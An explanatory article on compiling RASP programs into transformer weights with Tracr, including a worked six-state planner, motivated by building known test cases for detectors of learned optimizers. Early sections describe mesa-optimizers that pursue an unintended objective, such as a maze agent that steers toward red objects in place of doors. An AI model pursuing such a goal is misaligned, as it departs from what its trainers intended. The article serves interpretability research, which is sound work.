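# Compiling search and planning algorithms into transformer weights with RASP and Tracr

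## What does it mean to compile a program into a transformer, and why compile a search?

A transformer is the kind of neural network at the core of today's large language models. What it does depends on its weights, the numbers it uses to multiply and add its inputs. Normally a training algorithm adjusts the weights over many rounds to improve the outputs, and nobody chooses the procedure that the finished network will follow. Compiling sets the weights without training. A person writes a short program, and a compiler (software that translates code from one form into another) works out weights that make a transformer carry out that program. The programmer therefore knows beforehand what each part of the network is for.

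The programs are written in RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), a small language whose operations mirror the parts of a transformer. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP as a way to reason about what transformers can compute, but did not cover producing actual weights. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler of the same name, from Google DeepMind, that does produce them. The paper's example programs perform simple tasks such as counting letters, sorting numbers and checking that parentheses balance.

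A search is a more ambitious program to compile. It considers several possible actions or plans and picks one by some criterion, as a chess program does. Some AI safety researchers worry that training could produce networks that run such a search without anyone asking for it, and towards a goal that nobody intended. They want tools that detect this, and they could test those tools on a network into which someone had deliberately put a search with a goal they had written themselves.

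### Inside a transformer

A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the toy examples below, each token is a single letter. The transformer's working memory is like a row of notepads, one for each token. At the start, each notepad holds only its token and the token's position in the row. The layers then run one after another. An attention layer copies information between notepads. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer does a calculation on each notepad separately. Both kinds of layer add their results to the notepads, where later layers can use them. After the last layer, the network reads its answer off the row.

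The notepads are the residual stream: the vector, or list of numbers, at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. If x stands for the whole row, a table with one line of numbers per position, then an attention head (one of several copying devices that sit side by side in an attention layer) computes

A = softmax(x W_QK xᵀ), and adds A x W_OV to the stream.

The matrix W_QK gives every pair of positions a score for how strongly one should read from the other. The softmax function turns each position's scores into positive weights that add up to one, so A is a table of how much each position reads from every position. W_OV determines what is copied and where on the notepad it is written. The MLP layer computes σ(xW₁)W₂, where σ is a simple nonlinear function that, in Tracr's networks, replaces negative numbers with zero.

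A standard transformer has a fixed number of layers, each with its own weights. A longer input gives it more token positions in which to store information, but no additional layers to process them. This limits which programs a person can write in RASP.

### RASP by hand

RASP has two kinds of variable. An s-op (short for sequence operation) holds one value for each position of the input. On the input "abc", the built-in s-op `tokens` gives [a, b, c] and the built-in s-op `indices` gives [0, 1, 2]. A selector is a square table of yes/no entries that records which positions each position reads from. An s-op corresponds roughly to part of the residual stream, and a selector to an attention pattern.

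RASP has two kinds of instruction. Elementwise operations change each position's value on its own, as an MLP layer does, so `indices + 1` on "abc" is [1, 2, 3]. Select-aggregate operations move information between positions, as an attention head does. `select` builds a selector from two s-ops and a test. `aggregate` takes that selector and a third s-op, and gives each position the average of the third s-op's values at the positions selected for it.

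Lindner and colleagues give a small example, `select(indices, [1, 0, 2], <)` on "abc". The list assigns 1 to the first position, 0 to the second and 2 to the third, and each position selects every position whose index is smaller than its assigned number. The three positions hold the values 10, 20 and 30, and the aggregate step then averages, for each position, the values at the positions it selected.

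| Position that reads | Its number | Selects a (index 0, value 10)? | Selects b (index 1, value 20)? | Selects c (index 2, value 30)? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | yes | no | no | 10 |
| b | 0 | no | no | no | 0 |
| c | 2 | yes | yes | no | 15 |

The third position averages 10 and 20 and gets 15. The second position selects nothing, since no index is below 0, so it gets a default value, here 0. A real attention head can't select nothing, because softmax weights always add up to one, so a compiler has to give that row a harmless position to attend to.

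RASP programs chain these steps. To reverse a word, each position must read from the position at the opposite end, which requires the length of the word, and no position has that at the start. Weiss and colleagues compute the length by marking the first position with 1 and all others with 0, having every position average the whole row, and taking the reciprocal. On "hey" the average is 1/3, so the length is 3. The expression `length - indices - 1` then gives [2, 1, 0], a selector matches those numbers to the indices, and an aggregate over the tokens returns "yeh". Letters can't be averaged, but when a position selects exactly one value, RASP passes that value on unchanged. The program needs two successive rounds of attention because the second uses the length computed from the first.

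Three restrictions keep RASP programs within what a transformer can do. Only aggregation can move a value from one position to another. A selector decides on each pair of positions separately, using only the values at those two positions. The language has no loop whose number of repeats depends on the input. This last restriction affects search the most, because the natural way to write a search is to keep trying candidates until one is good enough.

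Weiss and colleagues tested whether these layer and head counts also apply to trained transformers. They trained transformers of the size each program required, then smaller ones. On word reversal, two-layer transformers averaged 99.9% accuracy and one-layer transformers 23.1%. The RASP program for sorting requires two layers, but one-layer transformers reached 99.0%, apparently by counting how often each token occurred and using the small alphabet to work out the order from those counts. So a RASP program describes one way for a transformer to do a task, and training may find another.

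### What counts as a search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual definition of an optimizer, which is a system that internally searches a space of possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. The paper calls a network a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is used as the opposite of "meta") if training has made it an optimizer, and calls the network's objective its mesa-objective. The training algorithm is also an optimizer, called the base optimizer, and it has its own base objective.

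The two objectives can differ. In their toy case, a network learns to walk through mazes to a door, and every door in training is red. A network whose internal criterion is "reach the door" scores as well as one whose criterion is "reach something red". In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the second network competently navigates to a red object instead of a door.

Their definition depends on what happens inside a system, so good results alone do not satisfy it. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it runs no algorithm to do so. The person who designed it did the optimizing. Similarly, a network can play tic-tac-toe perfectly by following simple rules, without comparing any moves. An observer who saw only its games could not tell it from a network that looked ahead.

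A network compiled to run a search would be an optimizer, but not strictly a mesa-optimizer, because no base optimizer found it. "Compiled optimizer" is a better name for a network whose weights a compiler or a person set so that it runs a known search towards a known goal.

People disagree about what counts as search. *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, a forum essay, gives a narrow and a broad definition. The narrow one is a mesa-searcher, which runs an internal optimization algorithm, such as a planning algorithm, to help it reach an objective. The broad one is a mesa-controller, which is anything that effectively steers towards an objective, including thermostat-like strategies and a memorised list of moves that work. The researcher Richard Ngo objected that the broad definition covers any highly competent policy. That seems right, and it makes the broad definition a poor target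 for a detector.

The narrow version is also hard to apply in borderline cases. Another forum essay, *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, notes that one could argue a single attention layer "implements search", since it scans many inputs and reweighs them by a score. The essay considers this reading unhelpful, though it may still satisfy the letter of the definition. It expects networks to become search-like gradually, with no point at which search first appears. For comparison, it describes a chess grandmaster with one second to move, who calculates very little and relies on habits shaped by years of explicit calculation.

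This matters for compiling a search because RASP programs are necessarily tidy. If trained networks contain only stacks of heuristics, success on a tidy search may teach us little about them, and *Clarifying mesa-optimization* is pessimistic about carrying lessons on search from toy models to large ones. It argues mainly that a network that cannot reuse a layer needs new weights every time it repeats a step, and that heuristics are a better use of the space. The essay makes predictions but reports no experiments. For example, it predicts that a model trained on small knapsack problems (choosing the most valuable items under a weight limit) will not rediscover either of the textbook solutions. A commenter under the essay expected the opposite for networks with more layers than the largest item weight in the problem.

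The narrow sense is still the practical one for a compiler, since a programmer can write it down. The program generates or compares candidate plans, and an identifiable part of it, the goal variable, holds the criterion for choosing among them. Changing only the goal variable should redirect the search. Systems that don't meet this definition, such as a thermostat or a table of stored answers, can serve as contrasts.

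### Why researchers want a known answer

Interpretability is the study of how a network's internal workings produce its outputs, and its findings are hard to check. Suppose a tool reports that a trained network contains an inner optimizer. The report could be correct, or the tool could have detected something that merely goes along with search, such as skill at planning tasks. Scoring the tool requires already knowing what the network does, and nobody knows this in enough detail for trained networks of any significant size. A report that a network contains no optimizer is just as hard to check.

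Hubinger and colleagues thought it would be hard to tell whether a given model is a mesa-optimizer, partly because researchers could see so little of what happens inside networks and partly because "optimizer" has no general and precise definition. They also expected that anyone who wanted to produce mesa-optimization in the systems of 2019 would have to set up an artificial case. A compiled search is an extreme example of such a case. Its mechanism is known from construction, which removes the first difficulty. The second is only partly resolved, because whoever writes the program decides that it counts as a search, and a critic with a different definition can still reject the example.

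Lindner and colleagues make the general case for such ground truth, meaning a mechanism known in advance against which researchers can score a tool's findings. They compare current interpretability research to building a microscope lens without any familiar shapes to look at through it, and Tracr's compiled models serve as those shapes. They call evaluation on compiled models a minimum bar. A tool that fails on a network this clean has a serious problem, but success may depend on that cleanness.

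Another reason to compile a search is curiosity about what one looks like in weights. Readers of Hubinger and colleagues' paper have said on forums that they can talk vaguely about networks running a loop, but would much rather see the actual numbers. One asked for a network that takes a whole number n, tries each k below n^0.7, and keeps the k for which k² leaves the largest remainder on division by n. This takes a few lines of ordinary code, but for n around a billion there are roughly two million candidates, and a transformer that runs its layers once has to fit them all into its width or depth. A much smaller planning problem, with a handful of places and a goal among them, is a more sensible start.

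Nobody seems to have published a test of a detector on a goal-directed search compiled with Tracr, so much of this subject involves combining work that was done separately. Can a RASP program, and the transformer Tracr compiles from it, implement a real search with a swappable goal? If so, what would that transformer test about a tool that is supposed to find learned optimizers? And how different would it be from a trained network, given that none of its weights are learned?

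## How does Tracr turn a RASP program into weights?

Tracr needs a RASP program, the set of tokens that can appear in the input, and a maximum input length. The token set and the length have to be finite because Tracr lists every value that each variable in the program could take. It then calculates the weights directly from these values.

Lindner and colleagues use a small RASP program called `frac_prevs` as their main example of how Tracr works. For each position, the program computes the fraction of tokens up to and including that position that are the letter x.

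```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line gives each x a 1 and every other token a 0. The second builds a selector in which each position selects itself and every earlier position. The third averages the 1s and 0s over the selected positions. On the input x, a, c, x, the result is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

### The six steps

Tracr first traces the program into a graph, where each operation is a node and arrows run from each variable to the operations that use it. The graph starts from the built-in s-ops `tokens` and `indices`. In `frac_prevs`, `is_x` depends on `tokens`, `prevs` depends on `indices`, and the output depends on both `is_x` and `prevs`.

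Next, Tracr goes through the graph and infers which values each s-op can take. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, inputs use only the letters x and y and have a maximum length of three. Then `indices` can be 0, 1 or 2, `is_x` can be 0 or 1, and `frac_prevs` can be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1. Tracr's inference rules are simple and never miss a possible value, though they sometimes include one that never occurs.

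Tracr needs these lists because it has two ways of storing an s-op in the residual stream. A categorical, or one-hot, encoding reserves one dimension for each possible value and puts a 1 in the dimension for the current value, so an index of 2 out of {0, 1, 2} becomes (0, 0, 1). A numerical encoding stores the number itself in a single dimension. One-hot is the default, but the programmer can mark an s-op as numerical.

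One-hot encodings represent values as labels, which suits letters, but they usually take more space than numerical encodings, which suit averages. An attention head averages the values it reads, and the average of two letters is not a letter, so a head in Tracr can move one-hot values only if it reads from at most one position at a time.

The third step translates each node into a piece of a transformer. An elementwise operation becomes an MLP block, and a select-aggregate pair becomes an attention head, in which the selector determines the scoring matrix W_QK and the aggregate determines the copying matrix W_OV. Tracr takes these blocks from a library that Lindner and colleagues designed by hand. It also makes small simplifications at this stage, such as merging consecutive elementwise operations into one.

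Tracr then assigns the blocks to layers. Ideally it would find the smallest model in which attention and MLP layers alternate and every block comes after the blocks it depends on. Finding this model is a hard combinatorial problem, so Tracr uses a heuristic based on the longest path from the input to each node. The resulting order is always correct, but the model sometimes has more layers than necessary.

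Operations that must run in sequence make a compiled model deeper, but operations that don't depend on each other can share a layer and make it wider instead. One of the paper's other programs calculates the fraction of opening parentheses so far and the fraction of closing ones, then subtracts. It uses `frac_prevs` twice, but its compiled model has as many layers as the model for a single `frac_prevs` because the two calculations run in parallel.

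The fifth step builds the residual stream. Tracr gives every s-op its own subspace, a set of dimensions orthogonal (at right angles) to all the others. The subspace stays reserved through the whole network, even in layers that don't use the s-op. This keeps s-ops from overwriting each other and lets a person identify what any dimension holds. It also leaves a lot of space unused, which Lindner and colleagues tried to reduce through compression.

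Finally, Tracr writes out the matrices. It combines parallel heads into one attention layer and parallel MLP blocks into one MLP layer. It splits W_QK into separate query and key matrices, and W_OV into value and output matrices, since standard transformer code stores them that way. The program determines the number of layers and the width of the residual stream.

Tracr uses an intermediate language called Craft between the RASP program and the final matrices. Lindner and colleagues compare it to assembly language, the low-level code that ordinary compilers produce on the way to machine code. Craft does linear algebra on named dimensions, such as `tokens:x` or `is_x`, so one can define a matrix by specifying which dimension it reads and which it writes, without tracking row and column numbers.

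Craft is also independent of any particular transformer code, so supporting a different implementation means rewriting only the last step. Tracr itself outputs a model in Haiku, a Python library for neural networks. In the code's documentation, DeepMind describes this as a reference model and expects users to write their own adapter if they want the weights in another format. Testing an interpretability tool built for a different library would require such an adapter.

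### Following one program through the layers

The compiled `frac_prevs` model in the paper accepts the letters a, b, c and x and has 14 residual dimensions. Twelve hold the input: six for tokens (the four letters, a beginning-of-sequence token and a padding token for short inputs), five for positions, and one called `one`, which always contains 1 so that other parts of the network can use it as a constant. The remaining two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`, both as plain numbers.

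The model has four layers, two of which are idle, meaning they add nothing to the residual stream. Tracr's transformers always start with an attention layer and end with an MLP layer. The program's first operation needs an MLP, so the first attention layer is idle. The first MLP layer computes `is_x`, the second attention layer computes `frac_prevs`, and the last MLP layer is idle.

The table follows the input x, a, c, x, with the beginning-of-sequence token (BOS) in front.

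| Position | Dimensions that start at 1 | `is_x` after the first MLP layer | `frac_prevs` after the second attention layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOS | `tokens:bos`, `one` | 0 | 0 |
| x | `tokens:x`, `indices:0`, `one` | 1 | 1 |
| a | `tokens:a`, `indices:1`, `one` | 0 | 1/2 |
| c | `tokens:c`, `indices:2`, `one` | 0 | 1/3 |
| x | `tokens:x`, `indices:3`, `one` | 1 | 1/2 |

The last x reads from four positions that hold 1, 0, 0 and 1, which average to 1/2. After the fourth layer, the network reads its answer from the `frac_prevs` dimension.

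Most of the weights are zero. In the head that computes `frac_prevs`, W_OV is a 14-by-14 matrix with one non-zero entry, which copies from `is_x` to `frac_prevs`. W_QK has 16 non-zero entries out of 196. Fifteen correspond to pairs in which the key position is at or before the query position, and the sixteenth involves the BOS token.

### How a selector becomes an attention pattern

To turn a selector's yes/no entries into attention weights, Tracr makes the scores very large before the softmax. The formula is

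W_QK = (1/T)(D + B).

The paper calls D the direct attention matrix. It has a 1 for every pair of values that the selector accepts and a 0 elsewhere. If the reading position has index 3 and the other position has index 1, multiplying D by their one-hot vectors picks out the entry for that pair. D can therefore represent any yes/no test on two one-hot encoded values. B concerns only the BOS token. T is the temperature, and the inverse temperature 1/T is 100 by default.

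Without this factor, the head would be inaccurate. In the example, the letter a should read equally from itself and the x before it. With an inverse temperature of 1, those two positions have a score of 1, the BOS token has 1/2, and the two later positions have 0. The softmax raises e to the power of each score, so the later positions still get about 11% of the attention each, and the head would output about 0.41 instead of 0.5. With an inverse temperature of 100, the scores are 100, 50 and 0, so the unselected positions get almost no attention and the output rounds to 0.5.

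The keys and queries that a selector compares have to be categorical. If each were a single number, the head could only multiply the two to get a score. For a given query, the score would then rise or fall steadily as the key increased, so the head would attend to the largest or smallest key. It couldn't pick out a value in the middle, which a test such as "equal to 3" requires.

When a position selects nothing, it attends to the BOS token. Without that token, every score in the position's row would be 0 and the head would spread its attention evenly, which DeepMind's documentation points out is also what happens when a position selects everything. To prevent this, the matrix B gives the BOS token a score of 1/2 before scaling. If at least one position has a score of 1, the BOS token gets almost no attention. If none does, the BOS token gets nearly all of it, and the result is 0 because the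 token holds no value for the s-op. Lindner and colleagues note that trained models sometimes show similar behaviour.

### Lookup tables and counting

MLP blocks with categorical inputs and outputs are lookup tables. Each input value has its own dimension, so the weights only have to connect that dimension to the right output. Computing `is_x` takes a single connection from `tokens:x`.

A function of two categorical s-ops needs a larger table. The first half of the MLP encodes every possible pair of values, and the second half looks up the answer for the pair that is present. A hidden unit can detect one pair by adding the two relevant dimensions and subtracting 1. The result is 1 if both values are present and 0 or less otherwise, and the nonlinear function turns negative results into 0.

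Tracr's elementwise maps take at most two inputs, because each additional input multiplies the number of possible combinations. A program can combine more inputs by chaining maps, which sometimes requires far fewer hidden units. Adding three digits in one table would require 1,000 hidden units. Adding two of them first takes 100, and since their sum has only 19 possible values, adding the third takes another 190. The chain needs more layers, though, and it doesn't reduce the number of hidden units if the first map's output must preserve both input values.

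For numerical inputs, the MLP divides the number line into buckets and gives each bucket an output. Tracr's second compilation step determines which numbers can occur, so Tracr can place the buckets around them.

Tracr combines these pieces in `selector_width`, an operation that counts how many positions each position selects. A pure RASP program can compute this, but Tracr has a more efficient version that uses the BOS token, which RASP programs cannot access. An attention head uses the selector's pattern but also always attends to the BOS token, so B gives that token a score of 1 instead of 1/2. If a position selects w positions, the head divides its attention equally among those and the BOS token. It copies a 1 from the BOS token and a 0 from everywhere else, so its output is x = 1/(1 + w). An MLP then computes w = 1/x − 1.

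For the word "hey", a selector that accepts everything gives the BOS token a quarter of the attention, so the count is 4 − 1 = 3, the length of the word. If a position selects nothing, the BOS token gets all of the attention and the count is 0. The head's possible outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which get closer together as the count grows. 1/50 and 1/51 differ by only about 0.0004, so counting over long inputs needs finely placed buckets.

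Sorting relies on this operation. Given 3, 5, 4, 2, the program counts how many tokens are smaller than each token. The counts are 1, 3, 2 and 0, which are the tokens' positions in the sorted output. A second attention head then copies to each position the token whose count equals that position's index, producing 2, 3, 4, 5.

### What Tracr cannot compile

Lindner and colleagues compiled programs for every task in Weiss and colleagues' paper, but they had to rewrite some of them, mostly because Tracr restricts how selectors can be combined. RASP allows a program to combine selectors with "and", "or" and "not". Tracr supports this only in simple cases where the selectors compare the same two s-ops, because an attention head computes a single score for each pair of positions.

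The compiler can implement "not" by flipping every entry in the table. It can also implement "and" in isolation by adding the two direct attention matrices. The sum is 2 where both selectors are true and at most 1 elsewhere, so a BOS score of 3/2 separates the two cases. The same sum fails for "or" because positions where both selectors are true score 2 and positions where only one is true score 1, although they should all receive equal attention. After scaling by 100, the scores are 200 and 100, and a position with 200 takes practically all of the attention.

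Unlike in ordinary logic, "not" and "and" are not enough to build "or" here, because the "and" construction is correct only after the softmax. Before the softmax, its scores are a mixture of zeros, ones and twos, so further operations on them give wrong results.

Lindner and colleagues prove that this limitation extends beyond one construction. Their Lemma F.1 concerns two selectors whose four input s-ops occupy separate, orthogonal subspaces. If some attention matrix on those subspaces, together with some score for the BOS token, produces the "or" of the two selectors as the temperature approaches zero, then either one selector gives the same answer for every pair of positions or both are rank-1. A selector is rank-1 if its test splits into a condition on the reading position and a separate condition on the position it reads from. For example, testing whether the reading position holds a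 vowel and the other holds a consonant is rank-1, but testing whether both hold the same letter is not.

To see why, suppose every token has a letter and a colour, and each position should read from all tokens that share its letter or its colour. The score is a sum of terms, and the term that compares the two letters doesn't change with the colours. Tokens that share the reading position's colour all qualify, whatever their letters, so they must all have the same score. This has to be true whatever letter the reading position has, so changing that letter cannot change how the head ranks the other tokens' letters. But among tokens of a different colour, only those with the reading position's letter qualify, so there the ranking has to depend on that letter, and no single matrix can score both groups correctly.

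The lemma has exceptions. If no token can pass both tests, the sum is always 0 or 1 and works as an "or". If both selectors compare the same two s-ops, the programmer can combine their tests in one selector, such as `select(tokens, indices, q <= k or q == "a")`. The paper leaves open whether "or" is possible for rank-1 selectors.

There is also a general workaround, which is to compute pairs in advance. One new s-op holds the pair of values that the two selectors would look up at the position being read, and another holds the pair from the reading position. A single selector can then apply any test to these pairs, including "or". However, the pairs take up many more dimensions. If each of the four original s-ops has 10 possible values, together they take up 40 dimensions, while the two new ones have 100 possible values each and need 200 more. An MLP layer must also compute the pairs before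 the attention head can use them.

Tracr leaves this rewriting to the programmer, partly because it makes the model larger and partly because doing it automatically would break the one-to-one match between selectors in the program and heads in the network. That match is a large part of what makes a compiled model useful as a known answer. The added size matters especially for search, which often has to track combinations, such as a place and the number of steps taken to reach it.

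A program can sometimes be rewritten to avoid a combined selector. The original RASP program for sorting used one to handle duplicates, placing a token earlier if it was smaller, or if it was equal and appeared first. Lindner and colleagues instead add a small multiple of each token's position to its value, which breaks ties, so an ordinary selector is enough.

Tracr's models have no layer norm, an operation in most language models that rescales the vector at each position before a layer reads it. Layer norm would break a compiled model, which depends on exact values. If `frac_prevs` is 1/2, the next layer has to read 1/2 from the dimension that stores it, and rescaling would change that value by an amount that depends on everything else at that position.

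RASP also assumes that every position can read from every other, but most language models use causal attention, in which a position can read only from itself and earlier positions. Tracr can compile causal models, but some programs then need changes. `frac_prevs` becomes simpler because it no longer needs its own selector for previous positions. Weiss and colleagues' program for computing the input's length stops working because early positions cannot read from later ones.

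A compiled model also needs new layers each time a program repeats a step on the previous result. A later compiler, *ALTA*, builds on RASP and Tracr. It can express loops and compile them to a Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly.

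## Can a RASP program carry out a search?

A RASP program can carry out a search if the programmer decides in advance how many steps the search may take. The small planner below illustrates this. It is an invented example that nobody has run through Tracr, so the sizes given for it come from applying Lindner and colleagues' compilation rules by hand.

### A planner for six states

The planner works on a map of six places, called states and numbered 0 to 5. Each state has two actions. Action A leads from state 0 to 1, from 1 to 2, and from every other state to 5. Action B leads from state 0 to 3, from 1 to 0, from 2 to 1, from 3 to 4, from 4 to 2, and from 5 to 0. The goal is to reach state 5 in as few moves as possible.

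Each state gets one position in the input, so position 3 does the calculations for state 3. The program works backwards from the goal. It gives the goal a distance of 0 and every other state a distance of infinity, which means that it has found no route yet. It then updates every distance with the same rule:

d(i) = min( d(i), 1 + min( d(A(i)), d(B(i)) ) )

A(i) and B(i) are the states that the two actions lead to from state i. The inner minimum picks the neighbour closer to the goal, the 1 counts the move to that neighbour, and the outer minimum keeps the old distance if it was shorter. One update of all six states is a sweep. With two sweeps, the program looks like this:

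```
A = [1, 2, 5, 5, 5, 5]
B = [3, 0, 1, 4, 2, 0]

to_A = select(indices, indices, k == A[q])
to_B = select(indices, indices, k == B[q])

d0 = 0 if indices == 5 else inf

m1 = min(aggregate(to_A, d0), aggregate(to_B, d0))
d1 = min(d0, 1 + m1)

m2 = min(aggregate(to_A, d1), aggregate(to_B, d1))
d2 = min(d1, 1 + m2)

action = "A" if aggregate(to_A, d2) <= aggregate(to_B, d2) else "B"
```

In the selectors, `q` is the index of the reading position and `k` is the index of the position it might read from. The two selectors encode the map. In `to_A`, for example, position 0 selects only position 1 because action A leads from state 0 to state 1. The line for `d0` is a lookup table on the position number and the only line that refers to the goal. MLP layers compute the minimums, also by lookup. Since every position selects exactly one position, the attention heads can move distances, including infinity,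 as one-hot labels.

| State | A leads to | B leads to | Start | After sweep 1 | After sweep 2 | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | ∞ | ∞ | 2 | B |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | ∞ | ∞ | 2 | A |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | ∞ | 1 | 1 | A |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | ∞ | 1 | 1 | A |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | ∞ | 1 | 1 | A |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A |

In the first sweep, states 2, 3 and 4 get a distance of 1 because action A takes them to state 5. In the second, state 0's distance becomes 2 because its neighbours, states 1 and 3, have distances of infinity and 1. State 1 also gets a distance of 2, through state 2. A third sweep would change nothing. The last line compares the two neighbours' distances again. From state 0, action A leads to state 1, which is two moves from the goal, and action B leads to state 3, which is one move away, so the program outputs B.

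That last comparison looks one move ahead, so one sweep would have been enough to get the actions right. The second sweep is needed only to get the distances right. Always choosing A would also reach state 5 from every state, but it would take three moves from state 0 instead of two.

This program is a search in the narrow sense, with `d0` as its goal variable.

### Layers, heads and dimensions

Compiled with two sweeps, the planner would have 12 layers. An MLP layer sets up `d0`. Each sweep then needs an attention layer to fetch the two neighbours' distances, an MLP layer for the inner minimum and another MLP layer for the outer one. The minimums need separate layers because the outer one uses the inner one's result and Tracr's tables take at most two inputs. Since attention and MLP layers alternate, an idle attention layer separates the two minimums. A final attention layer and MLP layer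 choose the action.

Every aggregate becomes its own attention head, even when two aggregates share a selector. The planner therefore has six heads, two in each working attention layer, and its weights contain three copies of the map.

The residual stream would have 44 dimensions. If the six input tokens are copies of one placeholder letter, ten dimensions hold the input: three for tokens (the letter, the beginning-of-sequence token and the padding token), six for positions and one for the constant. The program's variables take the other 34. The set of possible distances grows with each sweep, from {0, ∞} to {0, 1, ∞} to {0, 1, 2, ∞}, and Tracr reserves new dimensions for every variable in every sweep. With K sweeps, the planner needs 4K + 4 layers, 2K + 2 heads and 2K² + 9K + 18 dimensions.

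Storing each distance as a single number would make the model much narrower, but Tracr's code can currently only average numerical values that are 0 or 1. A leaner program could store just a 1 if a state can reach the goal within a given number of moves and a 0 if it can't. One selector would pick the state itself and both neighbours, and an average above zero would mean that at least one of them can reach the goal. A sweep would then take one head and one MLP layer. The program would lose the distances, though, and would have to work out which neighbour connected to the goal earlier.

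One objection to the planner as a test case is that its map and goal are fixed in the weights, so it always outputs B, A, A, A, A, A. A single MLP layer with a six-entry table from state to action would behave identically.

The search becomes useful if the input describes the map, so that the token at each position is a pair of numbers giving the states the two actions lead to. State 0's token would be (1, 3). The selectors become `select(indices, tokens, k == q[0])` and `select(indices, tokens, k == q[1])`, and the rest of the program stays the same. There are 36 possible tokens and about 2.2 billion possible maps, so a table with one entry per map is no longer practical, but the planner grows only moderately.

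| Version | Sweeps | Layers (idle) | Heads | Residual dimensions | Pairs in the largest lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed map, goal 5 | 2 | 12 (3) | 6 | 44 | 16 |
| Fixed map, enough sweeps for any goal | 4 | 20 (5) | 10 | 86 | 36 |
| Map given in the input | 5 | 24 (6) | 12 | 148 | 49 |

On the fixed map, the search needs up to four sweeps because the shortest route from state 2 to state 4 has four moves. On an arbitrary map of six states, the shortest route between two states can have up to five moves.

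A causal model would need another change, because state 0 reads from states 1 and 3, which come after it. The programmer could list the six states several times and have each list read from the one before. The two-sweep planner would then need 24 positions instead of six, and no fewer layers.

### Three ways to lay out a search

Instead of sweeping backwards from the goal, a program could score all possible plans at once, or build long routes by joining shorter ones. These methods differ mainly in whether they need a transformer with more layers or more width.

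The program can score all plans at once by giving each plan its own position. With two actions and two moves, there are four plans. From state 0, AA ends in state 2, AB in state 0, BA in state 5 and BB in state 4. An MLP layer can look up where each plan ends and whether that is the goal, and attention can then copy the successful plan to the output. This takes very few layers however long the plans are, but the number of plans doubles with each extra move, so plans of 20 moves would need over a million positions.

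The low depth also depends on the programmer calculating where every plan ends before compilation, which is only possible if the map is fixed. If the map is part of the input, the program can instead list possible sequences of states and check all the moves in a sequence at the same time. On a map of six states, a route of five moves has four unknown states in the middle, so there are 1,296 candidates. Choosing the best one takes two more rounds of attention, because a selector compares one pair of positions at a time and can't test whether a candidate beats all the others. The first round counts how many candidates are better than each one, and the second reads from the candidate with a count of zero.

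Tracr merges consecutive elementwise operations, so it would combine finding where a plan ends and checking whether that is the goal into one table. The compiled network would then have no separate place for the goal. This doesn't happen in the sweeping planner, because attention heads come between the goal and the minimums.

Sweeping costs depth instead. Every extra move in the longest route adds four layers, and each sweep needs its own copy of the map.

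Joining routes needs fewer rounds. Suppose each state stores its distance to every other state, counting only routes of up to some length. The program can double that length in one round by trying every state m as a midpoint:

D(i, j) = min over m of ( D(i, m) + D(m, j) )

Starting from single moves, six rounds cover routes of up to 64 moves. This requires a wider model, because each state may be a midpoint on the way to any other and so must store its distance to every state, not just the goal. In Tracr, each combination of midpoint and destination would need its own head, which makes 36 heads per round for six states. One MLP layer then adds the lengths of the two halves of each route, and three more find the smallest of the six sums for each destination by comparing them in pairs.

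| Layout | 6 states, routes of up to 5 moves | 64 states, routes of up to 63 moves |
|---|---|---|
| All plans at once | 32 plans of 5 moves | about 9 × 10¹⁸ plans of 63 moves |
| Sweeps | 24 layers, 12 heads | 256 layers, 128 heads |
| Joining routes | 28 layers, 36 heads per round | 88 layers, 4,096 heads per round |

On six states, joining routes takes more layers than sweeping. On 64 states it takes about a third as many, but the heads in the last round alone would write to 139,264 dimensions, while the sweeping planner's entire residual stream would have about 8,600. Much of this width comes from Tracr's one-hot encoding and its separate head for each copied variable, so a person setting the weights directly could probably use fewer dimensions.

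Trained transformers seem to use a version of joining. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), Saparov, Kim and He trained small transformers on maps without cycles. The network received the map, a start and a goal, and had to output the next state on a route between them. A network with six layers and one head per layer solved nearly all test cases, but only when the training examples ruled out shortcuts. Saparov and colleagues changed individual attention weights and inputs, traced which changes affected the answer, and found that each position stores the set of states reachable from its own state (or the set of states that can reach it). Attention merges these sets, so they can double in size at each layer.

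The trained networks did not double the sets as fast as they could have. One of them, trained on searches of up to 12 moves, also solved searches of 13 and 14 moves but no longer ones. Training failed more often as the maps grew, and using larger networks did not fix this. That a layout fits into a transformer is therefore only weak evidence that training will find it.

### The closest published programs

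The closest thing to a published search in RASP seems to be a set of programs in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024). The task uses a star-shaped map in which several arms lead out from one central state. The input lists the map's connections in random order, followed by the centre and the end of one arm, and the model must output the states along that arm. The first move is the hard part because each later move follows from the state before it.

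One of Frydenlund's examples has three arms of four states each, counting the centre. The centre is state 4, the target is state 7, and the correct path is 4, 8, 2, 7. One of the RASP programs starts at the ends of the arms and passes the identity of each end state backwards, one connection at a time. The connection from 2 to 7 starts with the label 7, which passes to the connection from 8 to 2 and then to the connection from 4 to 8. This pairs the first move, 8, with the end state, 7. The program processes the other two arms in parallel, which gives the pairs (9, 3) and (5, 6). It then picks the pair whose end state matches the target.

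This program resembles the six-state planner, with two differences. The arms never branch, so the program has no alternatives to compare along the way and needs no minimums. It also follows every arm to its end before it checks which one it needs. Whether this counts as a search is debatable. The program considers several routes and chooses one by a criterion, but all the work before the last step would be the same for any target.

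Three of the programs move one connection at a time, so the number of layers grows in proportion to the length of the arms. A fourth doubles the distance covered at each step, so it needs only a logarithmic number of layers, but it requires extra tokens to store intermediate results. If the connections within each arm stay in order, a fifth program can jump directly from the end of an arm to its start in a constant number of layers. The sixth works under causal attention, where information can only flow to later tokens, so it needs different rules depending on which of two neighbouring connections comes first in the input.

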